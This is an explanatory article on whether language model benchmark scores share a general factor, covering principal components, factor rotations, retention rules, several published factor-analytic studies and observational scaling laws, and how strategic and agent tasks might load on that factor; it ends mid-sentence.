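# Is there a general factor in language model benchmark scores, and where do strategic tasks load on it?

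## How factor analysis of benchmark scores works

A benchmark is a test for AI systems, with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Developers and outside evaluators run language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, through dozens of benchmarks in school mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and general knowledge, and increasingly in games, negotiations and simulated markets. Models that score high on one benchmark usually score high on the others. Researchers summarise this pattern with a *general factor*, a single dimension on which nearly all benchmarks load positively and which explains most of the variation they share. Both the idea and the mathematics come from psychologists' research on human intelligence tests.

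Most of the evidence for a general factor in language models comes from benchmarks that score answers to questions. It is less clear how this evidence applies to strategic tasks, where the result depends on planning ahead or on what other agents do. Factor analysis is the usual way to test whether models that are good at mathematics and coding also bargain and play games well, but its output is easy to misread.

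### The score matrix and the positive manifold

The analysis starts from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The set of benchmarks in one analysis is called its battery. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, built a score matrix from 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of its cells are empty, because early models have no scores on the newest benchmarks and late models often have none on the oldest.

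Benchmarks come in different units (percent correct on one, a chess-style rating on another), so the analyst first standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Write $z_{ij}$ for the standardised score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$. With $n$ models, the correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$ is

$$r_{jk} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{ij}\,z_{ik}.$$

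A correlation near 1 means that the two benchmarks put the models in nearly the same order with nearly the same relative gaps. It doesn't measure how well the models do in absolute terms, so if every model's chess score rose by the same amount, no correlation would change.

Benchmark scores show a *positive manifold* when every pair of benchmarks correlates positively. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in human test scores and, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), explained it by one underlying ability, which psychologists now call $g$. In human test batteries, this general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*).

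Language models show the same pattern, often more strongly. For eight benchmarks with enough models in common, Krakauer found that all 28 correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82. The calculation doesn't guarantee positive correlations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found weak or negative correlations between capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks. So strategic tasks could, in principle, fall outside this pattern too.

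### Principal components

A principal component is a weighted sum of a model's scores, $\sum_j w_j z_{ij}$. The analyst picks the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible from model to model, under the condition that the squared weights add up to 1. The solution comes from the correlation matrix $R$, the square table of all the $r_{jk}$. The weights satisfy

$$R\,w = \lambda\,w,$$

where the list of weights $w$ is an *eigenvector* of $R$ and the number $\lambda$, its *eigenvalue*, is the variance of the component. Each further component captures as much of the remaining variance as it can while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Every standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so with $p$ benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to $p$, and a component's share of the variance is $\lambda/p$.

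The *loading* of a benchmark on a component is $\sqrt{\lambda}\,w_j$, which equals the correlation between the benchmark and the component. Some authors call the bare weights $w_j$ loadings. The "loadings" of 0.44 to 0.46 for Krakauer's five core benchmarks are such weights. Multiplying them by the square root of the eigenvalue, $\sqrt{4.5}$, gives correlations of 0.93 to 0.98.

A small invented example shows what these numbers can leave out. Three question-and-answer benchmarks and three games correlate at 0.8 within each kind and at 0.5 across kinds. Weighting all six equally gives the largest eigenvalue, which is the sum of any row of $R$, $1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 3 \times 0.5 = 4.1$. Giving the question benchmarks a positive weight and the games an equal negative one gives the second eigenvalue, $1 + 1.6 - 1.5 = 1.1$. The other four eigenvalues, for contrasts between benchmarks of the same kind,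 are each $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$.

The first component therefore accounts for 4.1 of 6 units of variance, or 68 percent. All six benchmarks load on it at 0.83, so it does not distinguish games from questions. Another component, with 18 percent of the variance, only separates these two groups, and the games correlate more strongly with one another than with the questions. A dominant general factor can therefore coexist with a strategic cluster. Krakauer also uses a measure of effective dimensionality, $(\sum\lambda)^2/\sum\lambda^2$, which would be 1 if a single component accounted for all the variance. Here it is 1.98.

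### The factor model

Principal components soak up all the variance in the table, including whatever is peculiar to one benchmark, such as its answer format, its mislabelled items or plain luck. Factor analysis sets that part aside. With one ability $g$, the model is

$$z_{ij} = \ell_j\, g_i + e_{ij},$$

that is, score equals loading times ability plus a part specific to the benchmark. If the specific parts are independent of $g$ and of one another, two benchmarks correlate only through $g$, and $r_{jk} = \ell_j \ell_k$. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. With several factors the same model reads

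$$R = L\,\Phi\,L^{\top} + \Psi,$$

where $L$ holds the loadings, $\Phi$ the correlations between factors, and the diagonal matrix $\Psi$ the specific variances. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal components amount to this model with the specific part set to zero, which is a strong assumption when small changes to a prompt are known to move a model's score.

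One factor cannot reproduce the six-benchmark table. If $r_{jk} = \ell_j\ell_k$ held, then $r_{12}\,r_{34}$ would equal $r_{13}\,r_{24}$ for any four benchmarks. With two question benchmarks and two games, those products are $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Two factors reproduce the table exactly, and in more than one way, because the analyst can turn the axes of any solution in the factor space without changing the correlations that the model implies. Researchers use this *rotation* to get loadings that are easier to interpret.

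| Description of the same six benchmarks | Question benchmarks | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors, unrotated | 0.81 on factor A, 0.39 on factor B | 0.81 on A, −0.39 on B |
| Two uncorrelated factors, rotated | 0.84 on A, 0.30 on B | 0.30 on A, 0.84 on B |
| Two factors that may correlate (here at 0.63) | 0.89 on A, 0 on B | 0 on A, 0.89 on B |
| General factor plus one factor per group | 0.71 on the general factor, 0.55 on a question factor | 0.71 on the general factor, 0.55 on a game factor |

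The uncorrelated rotation in the table is *varimax*, which *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) defines as the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each factor. Its row shows no general factor, although the data are the same, because varimax spreads the common variance over separate axes. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, rejects varimax for this reason and uses an *oblique* rotation, which lets factors correlate. With an oblique rotation, the general factor appears as the correlation of 0.63 between the question factor and the game factor.

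A *bifactor* model has a general factor plus group factors. It best suits the question about strategic ability because it gives tasks separate loadings on the general factor and on their group factor. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six factor structures on more than 4,000 open models and preferred the bifactor model for their later analyses.

The choice of description also changes the reported percentage. In the example, the first principal component accounts for 68 percent of total variance and the bifactor model's general factor for 50 percent. The larger unrotated factor accounts for 81 percent of common variance, which excludes the specific variances. Two studies may therefore report that a general factor explains 50 percent and 81 percent of variance even when their correlations are identical.

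### How many factors to keep

The oldest rule keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds one, on the reasoning that a component should account for more variance than a single benchmark. In the example, it keeps two. But sampling error pushes some eigenvalues above one even when there is no factor, so the rule regularly keeps too many components, as *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains.

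*Parallel analysis*, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those of random data. The analyst simulates a few hundred tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, computes the eigenvalues of each, and keeps a factor only while its eigenvalue exceeds the average (or, more strictly, the 95th percentile) of the corresponding random eigenvalues. Comparisons of retention rules consistently favour it over the eigenvalue-above-one rule, according to *Risky Business*. Zhu applied it to 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 against a random threshold of 1.79, and the next was 0.91 against 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) likewise kept one factor for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

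Such results are weaker evidence against a strategic cluster than they look. Suppose the six-benchmark correlations came from 100 models. The component that separates games from questions has an eigenvalue of 1.1, but random tables with 100 rows and six columns have a second-largest eigenvalue of about 1.2 on average. Parallel analysis therefore discards the component, although the example has a game cluster by construction. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) uses a related threshold from random-matrix theory, $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$, which is 1.55 for $p = 6$ benchmarks and $n = 100$ models. An eigenvalue of 1.1 would exceed that threshold only with about 2,500 models, far more than anyone has tested on a set of games.

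Other versions of the test retain the separating dimension. The *empirical Kaiser criterion* lowers the threshold for later eigenvalues according to how much variance the earlier ones account for, but never below one. After a first eigenvalue of 4.1, the threshold is one, so 1.1 passes. *Determining the Number of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* reports that this criterion outperforms parallel analysis when factors correlate and batteries are short, as with a handful of games and a handful of exams. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* runs parallel analysis on shared variance only, replacing the ones on the diagonal of $R$ with the proportion of each variable's variance that is shared. In that version, the separating dimension has an eigenvalue of about 0.9, well above the few tenths at most for random data.

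*The Evaluation Blind Spot* notes that the number of eigenvalues above the noise is only a lower bound on the number of dimensions along which models differ. Factor analysis cannot detect dimensions that no benchmark in the battery measures, so a battery without negotiation tasks gives no information about negotiating. Also, $n$ models can reveal at most $n-1$ dimensions, however many benchmarks there are. The choice of models affects the result too, since mixing weak old models with strong new ones raises nearly every correlation.

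### A summary or a cause

Even if a general factor fits well, the statistics do not establish that models have some quantity of general ability that produces their scores. Spearman interpreted human test scores that way. Krakauer separates *psychometric g*, the regularity in the correlations, from *psychological g*, a real capacity that causes them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indices. Readings from a set of poor thermometers correlate because temperature affects them all. An economic index also summarises many correlated quantities, but the index does not make companies prosper.

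Godfrey Thomson offered the first serious alternative to Spearman's general factor. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice throws to imitate test scores and argued that Spearman's evidence was equally consistent with a general ability and with none. In Thomson's account, the mind has very many small elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a sample of them, so tests correlate because their samples overlap.

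A strong general factor can appear even when no skill is common to all the benchmarks. The six-benchmark example can be built from 72 independent, equally important skills, with each benchmark score the sum of 40 of them. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the fraction of their 40 skills that they share. If each pair of benchmarks of the same kind shares 32 skills, and each question benchmark shares 20 with each game, the correlations are 0.8 and 0.5 as before, and the first component again accounts for 68 percent of the variance. The overlaps can be arranged so that no skill enters all six benchmarks.

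Later theories describe the overlap in more psychological terms. The *process overlap theory* that Conway and colleagues defend holds that test items draw on several general attention processes and several specific ones, and that no single process is needed for every item. They concede that a single ability and a sampling model can both account for the positive manifold on purely statistical grounds.

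*Mutualism* drops the shared elements altogether. In the model of van der Maas and colleagues, abilities begin low and help one another grow:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, $a_i$ its growth rate, $K_i$ the limit set by a person's genes and environment, and $M_{ij}$ the help that ability $j$ gives to ability $i$. The limits are uncorrelated across abilities, so the model has no built-in general factor, yet the adult abilities end up positively correlated. If all the $M_{ij}$ are equal, the model implies the same covariance matrix as a one-factor model with equal loadings. In that case no analysis of the score matrix, however large, can distinguish the two models.

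The candidate causes are different for language models, but the ambiguity is the same. Krakauer lists the shared architecture and training objective, which would be something like a real common mechanism, along with the shared training text and the tendency of later models to be better at everything. Kearns adds model size. The cause matters little for predicting the next model's bargaining from its exam scores, as long as new models resemble the old ones. It matters a great deal to someone who trains a model hard on mathematics and expects its bargaining to improve too. If a single capacity drives both and the training raises it, bargaining should improve. Under the sampling account, bargaining improves only to the extent that the training improves skills that bargaining also uses.

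### What would count as loading on the general factor, or as a cluster

Strategic tasks *load on* the general factor if they correlate substantially with it. The cleanest way to check is to estimate the factor from the other benchmarks alone, so that the games don't help define the factor they are compared with. Strategic tasks follow *only* the general factor if they stop correlating with one another once it is held fixed. The correlation between two measures with a third held fixed is called a partial correlation. In the bifactor description of the example, two games have a partial correlation of 0.6 because they share the strategic cluster, while a game and a question benchmark have a partial correlation of zero.

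The blogger dynomight (2021), in *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, says that in a perfect one-factor fit, once you know $g$, one test tells you nothing more about any other. Readers objected in the comments that this is true of the unobserved $g$ but not of a score calculated from the tests, because when a sum is fixed, one part can rise only if another falls. With the first principal component held fixed, the games in the example correlate with the question benchmarks at −0.58. This negative correlation is mostly an artefact of subtracting the component rather than a real conflict between book knowledge and strategy.

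In a study of four benchmarks of paid professional and tool-using work, Zhu set a criterion for a cluster before looking at the data. The retention rule must keep a factor on which the benchmarks in question load at least 0.40, and more heavily than on any other factor. The same criterion can be applied to games and bargaining. Zhu's benchmarks failed it because parallel analysis kept only one factor. Zhu also left out one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the others. Three factors did slightly better than a simple average of the remaining scores, explaining 81 percent of the variance in the work benchmarks against 77 percent, but the advantage reversed when Zhu replaced linear prediction with decision-tree methods. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same scores, so a claim that strategic tasks do or don't form a cluster should name the test used.

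Games show a shared strategic ability only if they correlate with each other more than the general factor predicts. A component that separates games from questions doesn't establish this. If the games in the example correlate with one another at only 0.5, the same as they do with the questions, the second eigenvalue drops to 0.77, but its component still puts games on one side and questions on the other. In that case, the question benchmarks form a cluster, and the games have nothing in common beyond the general factor.

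Game scores may also correlate only weakly with other scores. A game's scores are noisy when each model plays few matches, and this noise enters the specific part $e_{ij}$ and lowers the loading. If half the variance in a game's scores is luck, their correlation with a perfectly measured ability cannot exceed about 0.71. A low loading can therefore mean that the game draws on some other skill, or only that the models played too few matches.

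## Question-and-answer benchmarks: one factor, three factors or more

Researchers who ran factor analyses on exam-style benchmarks between 2023 and 2026 found one, three or eight factors. The counts differ mostly because the researchers chose different benchmarks, rotations, and rules for when to stop adding factors. But in every study that reports enough numbers to check, a single dimension accounts for more than half of the variance in scores. The benchmark sets include almost no games, negotiation or planning tasks.

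### Three factors and one factor in 2023

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, took the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a suite of language tasks run by Stanford researchers. The models came out between 2020 and early 2023 and had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and got three.

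They named each factor after the tasks that loaded on it. *Comprehension* covers summaries of news articles and questions about stories and Wikipedia passages. *Language modelling* is mostly next-word prediction on samples of English text. *Reasoning* covers school mathematics problems and abstract pattern puzzles and also, less obviously, two tests of social bias and popular misconceptions. Together the factors explain 82 percent of the variance. The rotation was oblique, and the factors correlate with one another and with features of the models:

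| Correlation with | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | – | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Language modelling | 0.43 | – | 0.22 |
| Model size (logarithm of parameters) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.23 | −0.50 | 0.44 |

Larger models scored higher on all three factors, and size mattered most for comprehension. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was associated with better reasoning and worse next-word prediction. The language-modelling factor therefore partly reflects whether a developer instruction-tuned the model.

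The three-factor model fits poorly. Its comparative fit index is 0.70, where analysts usually look for at least 0.90, and its root-mean-square error is 0.26, where they look for 0.08 or less. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few language models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples. They found nearly the same three groups of tasks.

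The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it, in units close to standard deviations, while no other model scored above 1.04. They account for 78 percent of the variation in the reasoning scores. Without them in the sample, reasoning might not have emerged as a separate factor.

Although the paper concludes that language model capabilities are not monolithic, its data contain a strong general dimension. If $p$ benchmarks have a mean correlation of $\bar r$, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix cannot be smaller than

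$$1 + (p-1)\,\bar r,$$

because a component with equal weights on all benchmarks already has that much variance. The mean correlation among the 27 tasks is 0.56, so the first principal component has an eigenvalue of at least 15.6 and accounts for at least 58 percent of the total variance. That is near the top of the range for human test batteries.

Later that year, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) reported a single factor that explained 85 percent of the variance. The sample was all 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly downloadable models that the company Hugging Face maintained. Of the leaderboard's 60 subtests, 57 were subject exams from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that ranges from world history to virology. The other three were a science exam, a sentence-completion test and TruthfulQA, which measures whether models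 repeat popular misconceptions.

Many of the smaller models could only guess on the harder exams. Guessing gives a score of about 25 percent, so Ilić kept only the subtests on which at least 80 percent of models scored 26 percent or more. This left 22 subtests, 19 of them MMLU subjects, with a mean correlation of 0.84. By the formula above, the first component then explains at least 85 percent of the variance, which matches the reported figure. Results were the same for 88 models on GLUE, an older set of ten sentence-understanding tests, with a mean correlation of 0.84 and one factor explaining 85 percent of the variance.

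Ilić's choice of a single factor was partly a judgement. On the leaderboard data, parallel analysis suggested two factors. Ilić rejected the second because it correlated at 0.8 with the first, was the main factor only for TruthfulQA, and raised the explained variance only from 85.4 to 87 percent. With all 60 subtests included, the analysis gave three correlated factors, the same number that Burnell and colleagues had found. Ilić could not interpret these factors and attributed them to noise from guessing.

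That explanation is plausible, but the filter also removed MMLU subjects such as abstract algebra, formal logic and professional law. If models differ in some way other than general strength, the difference could well show up in those subjects.

Ilić also tested the factor's stability by drawing 20 subtests at random, splitting them into two batteries of ten and extracting a factor from each. Over 100 repetitions, the models' scores on the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average, so almost any ten subtests on the leaderboard rank the models the same way. However, both batteries came from the same pool of multiple-choice tests, so this check cannot show whether the factor extends to other kinds of task.

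### Why the share fell from 85 to 66 percent

The journal version, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), reports a new analysis of 591 models on 12 tests. The general factor accounts for 65.6 percent of the variance, with a mean loading of 0.81. The analysis also found a weaker factor, independent of the general one, for tests of knowledge and of reading and writing. The paper does not mention the earlier 85 percent, so the reason for the drop has to be inferred by comparing the two designs.

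Both percentages are the general factor's share of total variance, which is the average of the squared loadings. The mean loading was 0.92 in the preprint and 0.81 in the journal version, and squaring these gives about 0.85 and 0.66. The tests therefore correlated less strongly with the general factor in the journal version.

Removing near-copies of models probably explains little of the drop. The leaderboard contained many models that differed only slightly from one another, which can inflate correlations. The preprint used every entry, while Ilić and Gignac removed 85 percent of their initial 3,862 models as insufficiently distinct. But they got similar results from larger subsamples with looser filters.

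The change in tests is the more likely cause of the fall. In the preprint, 19 of the 22 tests were sections of one exam, MMLU, with the same four-option format and scoring. When nearly every test is an MMLU subject, variance that comes from belonging to the same exam is counted as general variance. The 12 tests in the journal version cover reasoning, domain knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Fewer of them are closely related, so less exam-specific variance is counted as general. The journal version also used newer models, so the share of the fall due to each change can only be estimated.

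A subject's loading can change a lot between analyses, as mathematics shows. In the preprint, college mathematics had one of the lowest loadings, 0.74. The models averaged 31 percent on it, not far above guessing, so luck caused much of the variation in their scores. In the journal version, a composite of algebra and statistics questions had the highest loading. Luck could also lower the loadings of games if most models in a sample can barely play them.

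Model size predicted the general factor in both versions. In the preprint, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between size and the factor was 0.49. In the journal version, the number of parameters explained about a quarter of the variance in general ability. General ability increased most between 100 million and 10 billion parameters and then leveled off.

Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects general intelligence or "artificial general achievement", meaning how much tested material a model has absorbed in training. This matters for strategic tasks because a factor that mostly reflects absorbed material could predict scores on another exam very well but fail to predict play in a game with unfamiliar rules.

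### Eight uncorrelated skills

For *IQ Test for LLMs* (first version July 2025), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues built a much wider battery and ran 60 instruction-tuned models on its 44 tasks themselves, instead of collecting published scores. Each score is an average over three differently worded prompts, which reduces the prompt sensitivity that Kearns warns about. The language model DeepSeek-R1 graded the open-ended answers.

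Their factor analysis kept eight factors, which they call skills. To name each skill, they gave two language models the tasks that load most strongly on it, then edited the models' suggestions. The table lists each skill with some of those tasks. The last column gives each skill's correlation with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one.

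| Skill | Some of the strongest tasks (loading) | Correlation with Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | Spotting paraphrases (0.86), sentiment of film reviews (0.83) | 0.70 |
| Entailment and bias | Whether a sentence answers a question (0.92), social-bias questions (0.73) | −0.81 |
| Long documents | Conversational questions about a text (0.88), news summaries (0.86) | 0.42 |
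| Truthful instruction following | Open-ended TruthfulQA | 0.25 |
| Specialised knowledge | Yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages (0.84), medical exams (0.80) | 0.65 |
| Social and ethical judgment | Detecting toxic comments (0.38), MMLU (0.33) | 0.39 |
| Precision | Summaries of long texts (0.78), mathematics problems (0.49) | 0.12 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | Graduate science questions (0.68), trivia (0.42) | 0.29 |

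The number eight comes from two rules: keep factors with eigenvalues above one, and keep enough of them to explain 85 percent of the variance. The first rule does little to exclude noise in a table of this shape. By the random-matrix formula from the previous section, the largest eigenvalue of pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns is about 3.4, and the same theory puts roughly 18 of the 44 eigenvalues above one. The second rule does not distinguish shared variance from noise. The sixth skill seems to result from this problem, since none of its loadings reaches 0.40, Zhu's minimum for a cluster.

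The analysis also could not have found a general factor, because its varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, as in the invented six-benchmark example. An oblique rotation or a bifactor model might reveal a strong general factor in the same eight dimensions. The paper's eight factors are therefore not evidence against a general factor, even though that is the highest count among these studies.

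Maimon and colleagues validated the skills in several ways:

- **Stability.** They removed 30 percent of the models at random, five times, and measured the angle between the new factor space and the original. It stayed below 14 degrees. Leaving out one task at a time moved the space by at most 2.4 degrees. With six or seven factors instead of eight, the angles rose to between 43 and 60 degrees as skills merged or vanished.
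- **Coverage.** The eight factors explain at least 62 percent of the variance in every task.
- **Prediction.** From a new model's scores on 12 tasks, they estimated its scores on all 44, with a mean squared error of about 0.10 on standardised scores.
- **Human preferences.** For 13 models with Arena ratings, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the rating.

The stability tests show that the eight-dimensional space is reproducible within this set of models and tasks, but not that the individual skills are the right axes, since any rotation spans the same space. A plain average of all the task scores correlated with the Arena ratings at about 0.86, better than the average of the skills, which points toward a general dimension. Averaging eight uncorrelated skills gives the weakest as much weight as the strongest, whereas a plain average of tasks lies closer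 to the dimension that most tasks share.

Some of the skills are hard to interpret as abilities. The entailment skill correlates at −0.81 with human preference, and two of the models that do best on it, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Koala, are small and old. Pythia-Chat-7B, another small open model, is one of the two highest scorers on graduate-level reasoning, ahead of much larger models. When factors are uncorrelated, a model can score high on one by doing better on a few tasks than the rest of its scores would suggest, even if it isn't strong on those tasks in absolute terms.

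This may also be why size seems to matter so little here. Only truthful instruction following correlates noticeably with parameter count (0.72), whereas every factor in the analysis by Burnell and colleagues correlated with size. The open models also ranged only from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and developers of most proprietary models do not disclose their size.

Maimon and colleagues fitted the skill factors to 48 earlier models and then used them to estimate the scores of 12 later ones. The error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. They interpret this as newer models moving within the same space of skills, but a changing factor structure would also produce an increase this large. Krakauer studied such changes over time directly.

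### One factor on newer benchmarks

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (March 2026) analyzed scores on the harder benchmarks that developers now use to compare models. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. A single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance across 156 models, which corresponds to a typical loading of about 0.87.

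This share lies between the two figures from Ilić's preprint and the journal version, although the models are several years more advanced and the tasks much harder. This suggests that the general factor is not a by-product of easy tests or of a leaderboard full of weak models. The paper concludes from the same number that many current benchmarks measure the same thing, so adding more of them teaches little.

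The paper responds with three new tests based on ones psychologists use with people. The first is a set of pattern-completion puzzles. In the second, the model opens boxes to find tokens that keep moving to new boxes. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. The box and card tasks run over many turns and require the model to use feedback from earlier moves, so they are closer to planning than exam questions are.

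Across ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks (95 percent confidence interval about 0.50 to 0.97). The image version of the pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual patterns, for which only six of the models had scores. The image version may measure a separate ability, or the models may simply have trouble reading images, since most did much worse when the tasks came as pictures.

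### What the batteries contained

None of these factor analyses includes a benchmark in which a model plays against an opponent or bargains with anyone. The closest tasks are these:

| Study | Models | Battery | Factors | Closest to a strategic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 HELM tasks: questions, summaries, classification, next-word prediction, puzzles | 3 | Law school entrance exam questions |
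| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 multiple-choice subtests, 19 from MMLU | 1 | None |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics | 1 general, 1 group | None |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks: 25 classification, 19 generation | 8 | Unnamed subtasks inside two BIG-Bench scores |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding and tool use | 1 | Multi-step computer tasks and simulated customer service |

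The law school exam in HELM requires a model to work out which arrangements satisfy a list of conditions, which is a little like planning. It also fitted the three factors worst of any task. The Bayesian analysis by Burnell and colleagues assigned it to none of them, and in the other analysis it loaded on reasoning at only 0.46. The models of 2022 may have been too weak at it for their scores to give a reliable ranking.

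BIG-Bench has more than 200 tasks, including a few chess puzzles, such as finding a checkmate in one move. But Maimon and colleagues entered it as two pooled scores, one for multiple-choice questions and one for generated answers. Even if they ran the chess puzzles, pooling would hide any difference between the puzzles and the other questions.

The 2026 battery comes closest to testing strategic behaviour. Judging by the paper's citations, its ten benchmarks include Terminal-Bench, in which a model completes computer tasks by typing commands, and τ²-bench, in which it helps a simulated customer who can also take actions. Both require several dependent steps, and in τ²-bench the result depends partly on what the customer does. Every loading in the battery is above 0.76, so both benchmarks correlate strongly with the general factor. This is some evidence that models that do better on exams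 also tend to do better on multi-step work. But the model and the customer in τ²-bench are supposed to share a goal, so the benchmark does not measure how a model handles an opponent with competing interests.

A battery with only two strategic tasks also could not reveal a cluster. Suppose both load on the general factor at 0.8, which leaves $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ of each score's variance unexplained. If the unexplained parts were perfectly correlated, they would add a component with an eigenvalue of at most $2 \times 0.36 = 0.72$, which even the eigenvalue-above-one rule would discard. At a more realistic correlation of 0.5, a battery would need at least five strategic tasks before their component's eigenvalue could exceed one.

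## Observational scaling laws and the prediction of agent tasks

Factor analysis describes existing scores. Researchers trying to predict scores on new tasks arrived at nearly the same mathematics by studying how models improve with size. They also tested whether exam-style benchmarks predict results on *agent* tasks, in which a model takes many steps in an environment such as a website, a simulated house or a game.

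### From training runs to public models

A scaling law relates a model's error to the computation, or compute, that its developer spent on training it. Within one family of models, meaning one design in several sizes, the relation is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes:

$$\log E_m \approx \beta_f \log C_m + \alpha_f.$$

Here $E_m$ is the error of model $m$, $C_m$ is its training compute, and the slope and intercept are specific to the family $f$. A developer who knows the line can estimate how good a larger model will be before training it. But fitting the line takes several training runs, and a typical public family has only three to five sizes. Points from different families don't fall on one line, because the same compute produces more ability in some families than in others.

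Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided new training runs by using models that developers had already released. They assumed that each model has a position $S_m$ in a small space of capabilities, that all families share this space, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability:

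$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f.$$

A model's score $Y_m$ on a harder task then depends only on its position, whatever its family:

$$\log\frac{Y_m}{1-Y_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha.$$

The logit on the left side converts a score between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number. The method needs it because the same gain in ability changes a score much more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. The second equation doesn't include compute, so it also works for models such as GPT-4, whose developers keep their training compute secret.

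### Three components from eight benchmarks

To find the positions, Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. These cover general knowledge (MMLU), school science, common sense (two benchmarks), mathematics word problems (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and a multilingual test. They left out instruction-tuned models at this stage. Fewer than 1 percent of the scores were missing, and they filled these in using the first principal component.

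They then ran a principal component analysis and kept three components, which together account for about 97 percent of the variance. The first accounts for nearly 80 percent and is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, so they call it general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming. A separate analysis of instruction-tuned models gave a similar pattern, with the first three components accounting for 98.6 percent of the variance.

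The 80 percent is not directly comparable with Ilić's 85 percent, because Ruan and colleagues centred the columns of the score matrix but did not standardise them. Benchmarks on which models differ widely therefore count for more. Scores on HellaSwag run from 0.27 to 0.89, while scores on TruthfulQA stay between 0.32 and 0.60. TruthfulQA also fits the general pattern badly, since the smallest Pythia model scores 0.48 on it and the largest scores 0.33. Standardising would have given TruthfulQA more influence and probably lowered the first component's share.

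The sample itself also favours a large first component, because the training compute of the models differs by a factor of nearly 50,000.

Ruan and colleagues then compared the components with each model's training compute, which they estimated as six times its parameter count times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. Within each model family that has a consistent training recipe, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with $R^2$ above 0.9. The second and third components follow the same pattern more loosely.

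The last step is a regression that predicts a new task's score from the three components. Ruan and colleagues tested it by fitting the equation on models trained with little compute and predicting the scores of larger ones. They chose tasks such as unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction, on which small models fail almost completely and larger ones seem to succeed suddenly. For the tasks without arithmetic, they fitted the equation on the 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's small Llama-2 7B model and predicted the other 30. For the arithmetic tasks, too many of those 47 models were already nearly perfect, so they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute and left GSM8K out of the components. The components predicted the larger models' scores much better than training compute did. The formulas, which they had published in advance, also predicted the scores of 20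 models released after the paper's first version reasonably well. They reported this later check for reasoning and arithmetic tasks but not for agent benchmarks.

### Predicting agent benchmarks

For agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues predicted models' overall scores on AgentBench and average success rates on AgentBoard. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has nine tasks, all of which take several rounds of interaction. Ruan and colleagues extracted new components from seven standard benchmarks for instruction-tuned models, held out the top 10 percent of models on each collection, and fitted the regression on the rest.

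The fitted equation can also be written as a weighted sum of the standard benchmark scores, which gives the logit of the agent score:

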